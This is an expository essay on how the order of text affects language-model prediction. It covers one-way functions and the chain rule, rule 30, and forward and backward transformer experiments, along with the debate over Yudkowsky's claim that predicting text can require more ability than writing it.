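With unlimited time, a short program for a function is also a short description of its inverse, since one can try every input until one gives the right output. A time limit rules this out, and the chain rule can then fail. Finzi and colleagues prove this for one-way permutations. These are one-way functions that turn strings of $n$ bits into strings of $n$ bits, so that every string is the output of exactly one input. Let $X$ be a random string of $n$ bits, $f$ a one-way permutation and $Y=f(X)$. Their Theorem 13 states that

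$$H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(X\mid Y)+H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(Y)>H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(Y\mid X)+H_{\mathrm{Poly}}(X)+\omega(\log n)$$

"Poly" means the time limit is polynomial in $n$, and $\omega(\log n)$ is an amount that eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of $\log n$. In words, an efficient predictor that reads the output first has a higher total loss than one that reads the input first, and the difference grows with the length of the strings.

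The proof compares the four terms. $X$ is random by assumption, and $Y$ is just as random because a permutation only rearranges the possible strings, so each contributes about $n$ bits. Predicting $Y$ from $X$ adds almost nothing, because a program can compute $f$. The whole difference between the two orders therefore comes from predicting $X$ from $Y$.

Suppose an efficient model gives the correct input a probability $\phi(Y)$ after reading $Y$. Anyone could then draw one sample from the model and use it as a guess at the input, and the guess would be right with average probability $\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)]$. Since $f$ is one-way, this probability must be negligible, which means below $n^{-c}$ for any $c$ once $n$ is large enough. The model's expected loss is then at least

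$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{\phi(Y)}\right]\ge\log\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[\phi(Y)]}\ge c\log n$$

The first inequality follows from Jensen's inequality because $\log(1/t)$ is convex. A model that predicted the input well could also be used to invert $f$.

The theorem's proof assumes that one-way permutations exist and are hard to invert even for programs that receive some extra help for each input length. The proof guarantees a difference of only a multiple of $\log n$ bits, which is tiny compared with the $n$ bits of the string. Under a stronger assumption, that no efficient program can guess the input with a probability above $2^{-n/2}$, the same proof would give a difference of about $n/2$ bits. The theorem doesn't directly cover the prime experiment, because multiplying primes isn't a permutation. Most ten-digit numbers aren't the product of two primes below 100,000, so the backward model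 could also lose nats on the product.

A corollary by Finzi and colleagues shows that an efficient model can predict outputs from inputs almost perfectly and still be unable to infer causes from effects. Suppose such a model also correctly assigns every input the same probability. It then has the right prior and very nearly the right likelihood, which determine the posterior by Bayes's theorem, but it can't calculate that posterior. If it also predicts inputs from outputs, these predictions must contradict its forward predictions for at least one input, by a factor that grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

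### Rule 30 in both directions

Finzi and colleagues also looked for this difference in trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, using rule 30 on a ring of $n$ cells. They trained the models to predict the row after eight steps from the starting row, and to predict the starting row from the later row. The loss reached the ordinary entropy, its lowest possible value, in the forward direction, but stayed above that limit in the reverse direction for the ring sizes they plotted. They also wrote out one step of the rule in a small programming language designed to match what transformers can compute, which is evidence that a transformer can do the forward task.

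The models could not predict Rule 30 in the other experiment, even forwards, because they had to compute 48 steps at once instead of eight. A function that is easy in principle can still be too hard for a given model, depending on how much computation the model has available.

Finzi and colleagues call rule 30 a conjectured one-way function. With only eight steps, however, it is not one-way in the cryptographic sense. If $x_i$ is the old value of a cell and $y_i$ the new one, the rule is

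$$y_i=x_{i-1}\oplus(x_i\lor x_{i+1})$$

where $\lor$ means "or" and $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Rearranging gives

$$x_{i-1}=y_i\oplus(x_i\lor x_{i+1})$$

Someone who has the new row and guesses two neighbouring cells of the old one can therefore work out the next cell to the left, then the one after that, and so on around the ring. Each step back has four possible guesses, so undoing eight steps means checking at most $4^8$, or 65,536, combinations, however large the ring is. An ordinary computer can do this easily.

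The theorem doesn't apply to rule 30 either, because the rule isn't a permutation. It turns both a row of all 0s and a row of all 1s into all 0s. In the experiment, the transformers learned one direction but not the other, which illustrates how order can matter to a real model on problems far easier than those in cryptography.

### Sparse maps with dense inverses

Ordinary prose contains few hashes or products of large primes, so one-way functions may have little to do with why one direction is harder in natural language. The second explanation from Papadopoulos and colleagues doesn't rely on such functions. It uses artificial languages in which each text is $m$ random bits followed by $m$ more, each the sum of some of the first $m$, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. A matrix of 0s and 1s records which bits go into which sums, and it is sparse if most of its entries are 0.

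In a simple example with four bits, the sums are

$$y_1=x_1,\quad y_2=x_1+x_2,\quad y_3=x_2+x_3,\quad y_4=x_3+x_4$$

Each sum involves at most two bits, but recovering $x_4$ requires adding all four sums, because $x_4=y_1+y_2+y_3+y_4$. With 30 bits arranged the same way, the matrix has 59 ones and its inverse has 465. The number of ones is only a rough guide to difficulty, though, because a model that predicts the bits one at a time can use those it has already seen. Once it has $x_4$, it can add $y_4$ to get $x_3$.

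Papadopoulos and colleagues claim that the inverse of a random sparse matrix is typically less sparse, which they supported with a numerical check instead of a proof. In 30-by-30 matrices, the inverse generally had far more ones than the original, up to about 450 of the 900 entries, as many as if each entry were set by a coin toss.

Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained models on 25-bit languages of this kind and found that sparser matrices were easier to learn, though the results were noisy. In another experiment, a forward and a backward model both learned a 20-bit language almost perfectly, but the backward model took much longer. They then changed two, four or six entries of the matrix and trained both models for 400 more steps. The forward model had the lower loss each time, for example 0.354 against 0.371 after four changes. This is weak evidence that the forward model adapts faster,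 because the error ranges overlap in all three cases.

A program that knows the matrix can invert these languages quickly by solving a set of linear equations, but a model has to discover the inverse from examples, which is harder. With enough training, a large enough backward model should therefore be able to catch up, which isn't expected when the function is truly one-way. For functions that also combine bits with "and" and "or", Papadopoulos and colleagues conjecture, based on the belief that P ≠ NP, that the inverse is harder still and sometimes impossible for a model to represent.

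### Why human language might favour the forward direction

Sparsity explains why the two directions can differ, but not why the forward one should be easier in human languages. If the backward map were the sparse one, the forward map would usually be harder to learn. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the forward direction is easier because of the way people pass on a language.

In their model, Alice wants to teach Bob a new language by giving him examples. Both of them predict what comes next from what came before, and Bob already knows a related language. Alice can teach him the new one only if its forward map differs from the old one's in just a few places. The backward map usually changes in more places. Carol, an alien who predicts backwards, therefore finds the new language harder to learn than Bob does, even though she knew the old one equally well. If a language were easier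 to predict backwards, its speakers would gain by restructuring it, so over time languages should come to favour forward prediction.

This is a hypothesis about how languages evolve, and Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test it on the history of any real language. The forward direction is favoured because of the assumption that Alice and Bob predict forwards. That is plausible for people, who hear speech in the order it is spoken, but the same model would produce languages that favour the backward direction if both speakers predicted backwards, as Carol does.

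The hypothesis also concerns the average over a language, so individual passages can still be easier to predict backwards. For example, a factorisation that gives the product first is harder for a forward model than for a backward one.

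## Can predicting such text take more ability than writing it?

A list of factorisations is easier to write than to predict, because the writer can start from the primes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, used this difference to attack the common argument that a language model trained to imitate human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote the text.

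Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines someone in a box who has to predict the next word of every text on the internet. He asks whether this task requires more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of the text had. He supposes that the internet includes a list of triples, each giving the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. He concedes that no GPT will predict the list if the primes are large, but the list shows that a predictor may need more intelligence than whatever produced the text. A list of hashes, each followed by the text that was hashed, illustrates the same point.

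He also mentions the results sections of scientific papers. Researchers can run the experiment and write down what happened, but a model that has read only the methods would have to know enough about the world to work out what the experiment would find. This example runs forwards, from cause to effect. The difficulty here comes from a different source, since the writer has seen the outcome and the model hasn't. News reports are similar, because a reporter can describe an event that nobody could have foreseen.

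Yudkowsky also uses human error as an example. People make mistakes without trying, but predicting which mistakes someone will make takes considerable knowledge of that person. He compares the predictor to an actress who can know someone well enough to reproduce their errors on stage without being prone to them herself.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 post on the blog AGI Friday, restates the argument with an example credited to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that none of them understands. A patient who farms bats arrives with a cough and later develops a fever, and the doctor records both. A weak model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". The post argues that to keep improving, a model must at some point form a theory of the disease, though the doctors needed no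 such theory to write the histories.

The post doesn't measure when that point comes, and simple statistics might be enough for much of the prediction. A model trained on thousands of these histories would also have read about far more patients than any one doctor had seen. It could learn a pattern that all the doctors missed, such as a fixed delay between contact with bats and fever, without reasoning better than any of them.

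### Producing a text and giving it a probability

Yudkowsky contrasts GPTs with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces samples and another is trained to distinguish them from real data. To produce a convincing hash and plaintext, a program can choose the plaintext, compute its hash and print the hash first. A predictor can't choose the plaintext first, because the text it is reading has already fixed the hash.

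A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explained why training would discourage this trick. Suppose a model secretly draws 1,000 phrases at random, computes their hashes and predicts only characters that fit at least one of them. Text sampled from this model would contain only correctly matched hashes and phrases. In training, however, the model has to predict hashes that it didn't choose. People usually write a SHA-256 hash as 64 characters with 16 possible values each. About 62 of the secret hashes would share the real hash's first character, about four its first two, and probably none its first three. Once no secret hash matched, the model would give the real character a probability of zero, and its log loss would be infinite.

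A model that gives each of the 16 possible characters the same probability has a log loss of only 2.77 nats per character. When asked to write such a pair, it produces a random-looking hash followed by an unrelated phrase. This is a worse pair than the first model writes, but log loss favours the model with equal probabilities because it predicts real pairs better.

Finzi and colleagues argue that this applies to any model trained to maximise the probability of its data, whatever order it works in. Such a model must assign a probability to any text it is given, which can require working out hidden causes, whereas a sampler can choose the causes itself. Their example is the variational autoencoder, which includes a network trained to estimate the posterior over hidden causes. Once the model is trained, that network isn't needed to generate samples.

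Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, noted a limit to the contrast with GANs in a comment on the essay. A GAN that had to continue a given text convincingly would have an even harder task than prediction. Given a real hash, for example, it would have to find a matching plaintext.

### Circuits and the NP oracle

On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a commenter called titotal objected to the essay, arguing that a model trained on human chess games would learn to play like a human and would lose badly to a dedicated chess program. Tom Shlomi agreed that a predictor of each step in a computation, given the steps before it, can't outdo the computation. But he replied that texts often describe outcomes before the events that led to them. His examples included chess games headed by the winner's name and texts that list the outputs of circuits before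 the inputs. He wrote that a good enough predictor of the circuit texts would be an NP oracle.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of a given kind in a single step. An NP oracle does this for every question in NP.

The circuits here are networks of logic gates, which combine bits with "and", "or" and "not". Computing a circuit's output from its inputs is quick. Telling whether any input makes a given circuit output 1 is, as far as anyone knows, much harder. With 300 input bits, there are about $10^{90}$ possible inputs. The question is in NP because a program can check an input that works by running the circuit. It is also one of the hardest questions in NP, because a program can efficiently turn any other NP question into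 this form. To factor 437, for instance, one could build a circuit that multiplies two numbers greater than 1 and outputs 1 only if the product is 437.

Suppose a large collection of texts describes circuits of every kind, each followed by its output and then by the randomly chosen inputs that produced it. To find out whether a new circuit can output 1, one would give an ideal predictor the circuit's description and an output of 1, let it fill in the inputs, and run the circuit on them. If the circuit outputs 1, the answer is yes. If no inputs can make it output 1, whatever the predictor writes will fail this check.

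The ideal predictor's probabilities could also be used to count the inputs that work. Suppose a circuit has three input bits and outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. The inputs that work are 110, 101, 011 and 111. Three of these begin with 1, so the predictor gives a first bit of 1 a probability of 3/4. Two of those three have 1 as the second bit, so that bit gets a probability of 2/3. The third bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1. The input 111 therefore gets a probability of 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the reciprocal, 4, is the number of inputs that work.

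Writing these texts takes almost no ability. The author picks a circuit, tosses coins for the inputs, runs the circuit and prints the output before the inputs. Shlomi did not expect any real model to become an NP oracle, and thought GPT-9 almost certainly wouldn't. He attributed this to the limits of training and of the models, and said the loss function imposed no such limit.

### The murderer's name

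Shlomi concedes too much about texts that follow the order of a computation if the text leaves something out. Detective stories are the usual example. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2019 that a model that can predict the criminal's name at the point where a murder mystery reveals it must have inferred the culprit from the evidence.

Finzi and colleagues quote Sutskever and point out that the book's author need not have made the same inference. The author may have chosen the murderer first and then invented a story to fit. Because the book doesn't reveal the murderer until the end, a predictor has to work out who it is from the clues.

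The word "must" in Sutskever's argument is too strong for any single book. A model may have memorised the ending of a famous novel, or learned that the culprit is rarely the obvious suspect. These shortcuts would improve its predictions across many books without reasoning about alibis. To rule them out, an experimenter would need new stories in which the genre's usual patterns pointed to the wrong person. A model that still gave the right name a high probability would have to be using the evidence.

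### Hidden bits and hidden probabilities

Finzi and colleagues built a version of the detective story that memory and genre can't solve. They start with random data $Z$, remove part of it with a masking function $m$, and also pass the whole of it through another function $f$. The model sees

$$Y=(m(Z),\,f(Z))$$

A short program can produce this data by drawing $Z$, running $f$ and deleting something, but the model has to predict $f(Z)$ without access to the deleted part.

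In one experiment, $Z$ was a row of 32 random bits, and $f$ was four steps of rule 30, the cellular automaton from the experiments on reversed order. The mask removed the first $h$ bits. If $h$ is 3, there are eight possibilities for the missing bits, and an ideal predictor works out which later row each one leads to. Suppose five of the eight give a 1 in the first cell of the later row. The predictor gives 1 a probability of 5/8, and if a 1 appears, it loses 0.68 bits and eliminates the other three possibilities. It continues until one possibility remains. If the eight possibilities all lead to different rows, the losses always add up to $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits.

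The trained models' loss settled at $h$ bits, but the computation needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with $h$. Finzi and colleagues say this is consistent with a model that tries all $2^h$ possibilities and discards those that don't fit the cells given so far. They infer this from the amount of training the models needed, which is weaker evidence than finding the procedure inside a trained network. Epiplexity, their measure of the structure a model extracts, also grew with the number of missing bits the model had to infer.

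The problem doesn't require computation to grow exponentially with the number of missing bits, as it did for these models. After four steps, each cell depends on only nine cells of the starting row. A program could therefore move along the row and keep a running probability for each of the 256 settings of the most recent eight cells. The computation per cell would be the same however many bits were missing. The transformers apparently didn't learn this method, which would have saved computation only when many bits were missing.

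The other experiment used Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A chain with eight symbols needs eight lists of probabilities, one for each current symbol. Finzi and colleagues drew these lists at random, hid $h$ of them, and trained a model to predict a sequence of 512 symbols from the chain. The model only has to look up the probabilities when the current symbol's list is visible, and when it is hidden, the model can count what has followed that symbol so far. Suppose all possible lists were equally likely at the outset. If B has followed A four times out of ten, the best estimate of the probability that B will follow A the next time is (4 + 1)/(10 + 8), or about 0.28.

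When only some of the lists were hidden, the final loss matched the lowest achievable by combining lookup with counting. The model first learned to look up probabilities. For the hidden lists, it initially relied on how common each symbol was overall, then learned to count what followed each one. Epiplexity was higher when the model needed both methods than when it could see every list or none. The program that generated the data had all eight lists and never estimated anything, so the model learned a method that the program did not contain.

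This is good evidence that prediction can require abilities that writing doesn't. It is not evidence of superhuman ability, since a person could also count the symbols by hand. Finzi and colleagues also conjecture, but have not proved, that there is no fixed limit on how much more structure a model may need than the program that generated its data.

### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Yudkowsky drew the stronger conclusion from his examples that the training task of GPTs is harder than being an actual human, and called this a "naked mathematical truth". Christiano agreed that GPTs are predictors and expected them to become much smarter than people in the limit, but he did not think this comparison meant very much.

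He explained why with a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a scheme that is secure only as long as nobody can factor the product of two large primes. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet someone who ignores the encrypted message and plays at random will win a third of the time, which is unremarkable. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the ability of a player who is far from perfect from how hard perfect play is.

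The same was true of the backward model that Papadopoulos and colleagues trained on products of primes. Perfect prediction required factoring, but the model probably did none.

A later reviewer on LessWrong defended *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* against objections of this kind. The reviewer read the essay as being about what training rewards once a model has reached human level. A model as able as a person could still lower its loss by becoming more able, so the task doesn't limit ability to that level.

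Training may reward an ability once a model has it without helping the model acquire it. Training changes a model in small steps and keeps going in directions that reduce the loss. In encrypted rock-paper-scissors, a player who has made some progress towards breaking the code wins no more games than before, so training has nothing to reinforce. By contrast, a partial theory of the bat farmers' disease would improve some predictions straight away, and a better theory would improve more of them. Hashes and large primes show most clearly that predicting text can take more ability than writing it, but the abilities they require are among the last that training is likely to teach. The case histories are weaker evidence, because it is harder to show that the doctors' knowledge would not have been enough, but they are a more realistic example of how a model could learn something the writers of its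 training text didn't know.

### What a limited predictor spends its effort on

Jan Kulveit, another researcher who commented on the essay, objected that neither people nor GPTs have unlimited resources for prediction. They have to decide how to use limited computation to reduce their errors, a problem he calls cognitive economy. We can therefore infer little about what a model will do from what the loss function would ideally reward. He noted that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that we learn very little about human abilities from this.

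Kulveit mainly objected to Yudkowsky's example of someone who makes up the words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has heard the first three words, has perhaps read everything the speaker posted on social media, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Kulveit thinks this would take so much data and computation that it belongs in philosophical thought experiments. In his view, a merely intelligent predictor would recognize that the words were random and use its computation on something else, especially if the process that produced them was hard to invert.

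He makes a similar point about mistakes. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to go through the same faulty process, which is also imitation. Predicting a random error is like predicting the lottery.

The detective story shows how small the reward for a difficult inference can be. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens and five equally likely suspects, and the culprit's name is a single token. A model that solves the case reduces its total loss by at most ln 5, or 1.61 nats, when the name appears. A slight improvement in predicting punctuation that lowers the average loss by 0.001 nats per token reduces the total by 100 nats over the same book. These numbers are invented, but log loss does give every token equal weight. A commenter called Ward A gives the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". People care about whether a model can name the country, but training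 gives "rainy" and "capital" just as much weight.

A model with limited capacity will therefore tend to learn to predict punctuation before it learns to work out who committed a murder. This affects the order in which abilities appear more than it limits which ones appear. Once a model has made the easy improvements, the harder ones make up a larger share of those that remain. Skill in weighing evidence would also lower the loss on court judgments, case reports and many other texts, so its total benefit is the sum of many small reductions.

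Kulveit also rejected the comparison between predicting text and being human. Part of what a brain does is predict its sensory inputs, and predicting the signals from a human retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. People predict their sensory inputs well enough to live, and GPT-4 could predict text, but neither could do the other's task. Kulveit therefore saw no sensible way to say which task was harder. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that people are next-token predictors at the same level of description as AIs, except that people's tokens are pieces of sense data.

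Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He had not claimed that predicting text is harder than every task a brain could be described as performing, and he agreed that such a claim would be false. He was arguing against the argument that imitating human text can't make a model smarter than the text. Kulveit accepted that this argument fails, and said he rejected only Yudkowsky's reasoning for that conclusion.

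One reviewer on LessWrong accused Yudkowsky of making a bold claim in the essay and retreating to a modest one in the comments. The reviewer thought the bold claim was false because more intelligent people are better at most of what people try to do, so intelligence above the human level would also help with the task of being human. The essay can be read as making the bold claim, since it calls the training task "harder than being an actual human" without saying how well the human has to do. The narrower claim holds despite all of these objections, and Christiano, Kulveit and Yudkowsky all accept it.

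### Copying the steps that people write down

Christiano also asked whether a model might develop powerful ways of thinking in order to predict what people will write, or might get most of its useful ability from the predictions themselves, by copying the steps of reasoning that people write down. Those steps lead to correct conclusions for the model for the same reason they do for people. We can't tell from the loss function which of these happens.

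Christiano proposed a way to test whether a model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. The model first predicts directly how a news story will turn out, then predicts what a person would write while thinking through the same question step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways, because a model picks up a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. For most economically valuable work, he thought imitating human steps would be more useful. A model that predicted almost perfectly would hardly need to copy anyone, but he expected AI to transform the world well before it became that accurate.

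If he is right, a model may learn more usable skill from a text that gives its reasoning in order than from one that begins with the answer, even when the second requires a harder inference. Models decoded far more shift-cipher messages when they wrote out their working. This fits his view but doesn't confirm it, because writing out the steps also gives a model more computation to use.

Developers have also stopped relying on prediction alone. The LessWrong reviewer who thought the essay's bold claim was false added that what a model trained only to predict human text could do had become an academic question by 2024, because developers were also using synthetic data and human feedback. The o1 model had extra training in reasoning, so we can't tell how much of its success with ciphers came from predicting text.

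## Do language models learn something different when the order is reversed?

An early experiment on how order affects prediction tested a person rather than a language model. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon had a subject guess a passage letter by letter, trying again after each mistake until the answer was right. The subject chose from 27 symbols (the alphabet and the space). In one variation, the subject had to guess each letter from the ones that follow it.

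Shannon called guessing letters in reverse order "subjectively much more difficult", but the scores were only slightly worse. The subject's first guess was right for 70 of 101 letters forwards and 66 backwards. Four letters took more than eight guesses forwards, compared with nine backwards. With one subject and about a hundred letters in each direction, chance could easily account for these differences.

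Shannon, who founded information theory, noted that reversing a language leaves its entropy unchanged. So if people find reversed text harder to predict, this is because of their own limits.

### Forward and backward models of web text

Papadopoulos and colleagues made the same comparison with language models. They trained pairs of GPT-2-style models, one forward and one backward, from scratch on CC-100, a collection of filtered web text. Both models in a pair had the same architecture and settings and trained on the same passages, which were 256 tokens long in the main experiments. The largest models in the table trained on about 27 billion tokens.

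| Parameters | English: forward loss (nats per token) | English: backward loss compared with forward | French: forward loss (nats per token) | French: backward loss compared with forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | 4.599 | −0.33% | 4.525 | +0.15% |
| 13.7 million | 4.064 | +0.10% | 3.964 | +0.63% |
| 22 million | 3.799 | +0.11% | 3.683 | +1.49% |
| 55.6 million | 3.416 | +0.26% | 3.293 | +1.64% |
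| 162 million | 3.081 | +0.49% | 2.979 | +2.07% |
| 405 million | 2.880 | +0.76% | 2.788 | +2.65% |

At 405 million parameters, the forward model's loss was lower than the backward model's by 0.022 nats per token in English and 0.074 in French, so it gave the correct token a probability about 2% higher in English and 8% higher in French, on a geometric average. Model size had a much larger effect than direction in English, where going from 162 million to 405 million parameters lowered the forward loss by 0.20 nats per token, about nine times the gap between directions.

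The gap also grew with passage length, which Papadopoulos and colleagues varied from 16 to 512 tokens. A model that sees only two tokens at a time just has to learn how often each pair occurs, which should be equally easy in both directions. The researchers infer that the gap comes from connections between distant parts of a text, which small models are also bad at using.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in all eleven languages they tested. At 405 million parameters, it was smallest in English and largest in French, Greek and Hebrew, where it was about 2.4% or slightly more. In Vietnamese it rose from 1.67% at that size to 2.81% at 1.6 billion parameters. Tagalog, which usually puts the verb first, had a gap of 1.48%, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on one particular word order. The right-to-left scripts of Arabic and Hebrew make no difference, because a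 model gets the tokens in the order a speaker would say them. Papadopoulos and colleagues could not explain why the gap is much larger in some languages than in others.

The tokenizer was a possible source of error. It builds tokens by repeatedly merging pieces of text that often occur side by side, and Papadopoulos and colleagues had built theirs from text in the normal order. They therefore reversed the Greek and French texts character by character, built new tokenizers from the result and retrained the models, but the losses barely changed. They also trained the Greek models four times from different random starting points, which gave losses of 2.802 ± 0.005 forwards and 2.871 ± 0.003 backwards. The Greek gap is more than ten times the variation between runs. The English gap is only about four times that variation, but it grows steadily with model size, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

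Sahasrabudhe cites reports that models trained from scratch on reversed text can match the learning curves of forward models. These reports may not conflict with the measurements, because a gap of 1% or 2% is easy to miss on a plotted curve.

All of these losses are averages over every token, so they don't show which passages the backward models predicted poorly. A backward model reads the end of each passage first, so it gets effects before causes in a story told in order, and causes before effects in a news report that opens with the outcome. Web text contains both, and the average gap is only the net result. The passages were also short, since 256 tokens hold about 200 English words. Many abstracts are longer than that, so few passages can have included both a paper's findings and its full methods. The gap is good evidence that real models are sensitive to order, but weak evidence of how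 much harder text is to predict when the outcome comes first.

### Backward models with billions of parameters

*Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when an existing model continued its training on reversed text, the loss started high and fell rapidly within a few steps, but stayed above the same model's loss on forward text. The paper suggests that this was because the model had previously been trained only on forward text. If so, the result reflects the model's training history as much as the direction of the text.

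Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LEDOM* by training backward models from scratch on 435 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. They compared these models, which had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters, with forward models that had the same architecture and training data. The backward models learned more slowly and ended with a higher loss, so the gap also appears in models several times larger than those of Papadopoulos and colleagues.

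Yin and colleagues explain the higher loss by claiming that the text before a token is, on average, more informative about it than the text after it. As they note, an ideal predictor has the same total loss in both directions, so the claim can't be true for such a predictor. It is plausible only if it means the information that a model of limited size extracts.

They also compared the models on nine standard tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of them. The "chance" column is the score expected from guessing.

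| Test | Chance | Forward, 2B | Backward, 2B | Forward, 7B | Backward, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose how a passage continues | 25 | 57.4 | 54.5 | 67.1 | 62.4 |
| TriviaQA: answer factual questions | 0 | 40.2 | 19.8 | 57.3 | 39.1 |
| GSM8K: solve school maths problems | 0 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| HumanEval: write short programs | 0 | 8.5 | 2.4 | 13.4 | 1.2 |
| BoolQ: answer yes or no about a passage | 50 | 59.7 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 37.8 |
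| OpenBookQA: answer science questions with four options | 25 | 23.0 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 22.4 |

Yin and colleagues emphasise that the smaller backward model beat its forward counterpart on BoolQ and OpenBookQA. The OpenBookQA result means very little, because all four models scored at about chance. On BoolQ, the larger backward model did much worse than random guessing, which suggests a problem other than a lack of knowledge.

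The test format may partly explain the backward models' poor results. Yin and colleagues reversed the tokens within the question, the worked steps and the answer, but kept these three parts in their usual sequence. To a model trained to read pages from the end, this prompt resembles an unusual page with the answer at the top and the question at the bottom. The model also had to write its working backwards, producing the end of a calculation before the beginning. This is unlikely to help with a maths problem, and on GSM8K the larger backward model did no better than the smaller one. Yin and colleagues concede that such tests may understate what the backward models can do.

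They also claim that their backward model "excels at abductive inference". Given the story ending "That is why Mike gave up his job and started his own business", it wrote an earlier part in which Mike was the first college graduate in his family and had a good job that he didn't want to do for life. Given "+2 = 6", it put "2 + ½ × 2²" in front, which makes the equation correct. These are selected examples without scores, so they don't show how often the model succeeds, or whether a forward model would do worse if asked why Mike gave up his job.

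A more practical test used the backward model to check a forward model's answers to maths problems. The forward model wrote several candidate answers, and the backward model scored each one by how probable it made the question. Using this score improved results by up to 6.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 30 problems, so the gain was about two more correct answers. By Bayes's theorem, an ideal forward model could calculate the same score from its own probabilities for the question, the answer, and the answer given the question. The test is therefore evidence that the score is useful, but it doesn't show that a model has to be trained backwards to calculate it.

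*BayesPrompt* (2026) points out that a backward model develops its own internal representations because it is trained separately. An experiment on neuroscience papers suggests that two models can differ in this way and still learn much the same things.

### Picking out the real result

Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 models of three sizes, up to 774 million parameters, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. For the backward models, they reversed the order of the characters in the text, so that "neuron" became "noruen", and built a separate tokenizer.

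They then tested the models on BrainBench, a set of 200 abstracts that appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Neuroscientists had written a second version of each abstract that changes the result, for example from a decrease to an increase, but still makes sense as a whole. The task is to pick the real one. A model picks the version with the lower perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average log loss per token.

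The backward models had higher perplexity than the forward models at every size, both on papers they hadn't seen in training and on the BrainBench abstracts. They still picked the real result slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.238). The largest models in both directions did better than 171 human experts had done on the same test.

A model can be worse at predicting text but equally good at this task, because its choice depends only on which version has the lower perplexity. If a backward model's loss rose by 0.05 nats per token on both versions of every abstract, its perplexity would rise but its choices would stay the same.

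A forward model reads the background and methods first and tends to give a false result a lower probability than the real one. A backward model reads the findings first, and if they are false, it tends to give a lower probability to the methods that come next. A forward model also has to infer methods from findings when a paper opens with its findings. The backward models' success suggests that models can learn this inference about as well as the forward one. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an altered abstract may also contain small oddities of wording that either kind of model could detect.

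The result doesn't establish that the two directions are equally good. The comparison involved only three pairs of models. With 200 abstracts, the score of a model that is right about 60% of the time has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a small difference. The separate tokenizers also complicate the comparison. Luo and colleagues suggest that the backward tokenizer may have helped its models by producing more tokens related to neuroscience. It could also have affected their perplexity, which depends on how many tokens a text contains. The tokenizer check by Papadopoulos and colleagues suggests that the effect on perplexity is small and that the backward models really were worse at predicting the text.

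Luo and colleagues also examined which abstracts were difficult for the models. The models largely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.69, but the correlation with human experts was only 0.13 for the forward models and 0.05 for the backward ones. The backward models therefore seem to have learned something slightly less like what people know, though neither kind matched the experts closely. Luo and colleagues conclude that transformers are general pattern learners, and that their success with language isn't good evidence that they process it as people do.

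### Reordering the content and keeping the grammar

Reversing tokens or characters reverses the grammar of a text along with its content. With its words reversed, "The drug worked, so the patient recovered" becomes "recovered patient the so, worked drug The". An author can put the outcome first in ordinary English by writing "The patient recovered because the drug worked". A model processing that sentence still has to infer a cause from an effect, but it can use the English grammar it has learned. Results from reversed tokens therefore don't transfer directly to outcome-first prose.

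Grammar probably doesn't fully explain the gap that Papadopoulos and colleagues measured, because most grammatical links span only a few words and the gap grew with longer passages. But distant parts of a text are connected in many ways besides cause and effect. For example, writers usually introduce people by full name and then switch to surnames or pronouns, and a backward model processes these in the opposite order.

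Finzi and colleagues separated order from grammar more cleanly in an experiment with chess. They took a large collection of games from the website Lichess and wrote each one in two ways, with the final position of the pieces either after the moves or before them. The moves stayed in their normal sequence in both versions.

A program can work out the final position from the moves by following the rules, but working out the moves from the final position requires inference. In one of the sample games, White ends with a bishop on b3, and Black has pawns on a6 and b5. A strong player would guess, correctly, that the bishop first went to b5 and that the two pawns then chased it back, via a4, to b3. But one of Black's knights also went from b8 to c6, back to b8 and then to d7. The final position gives little hint of this detour, since a knight can go from b8 to d7 in one move.

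Finzi and colleagues trained models with 1 million to 160 million parameters on both versions. The two orders gave similar results with little computation, but with more, the models that saw the position first had a higher loss. They also had higher epiplexity, which means they extracted more structure from the games. Finzi and colleagues think the harder task forced these models to develop a better internal picture of the board.

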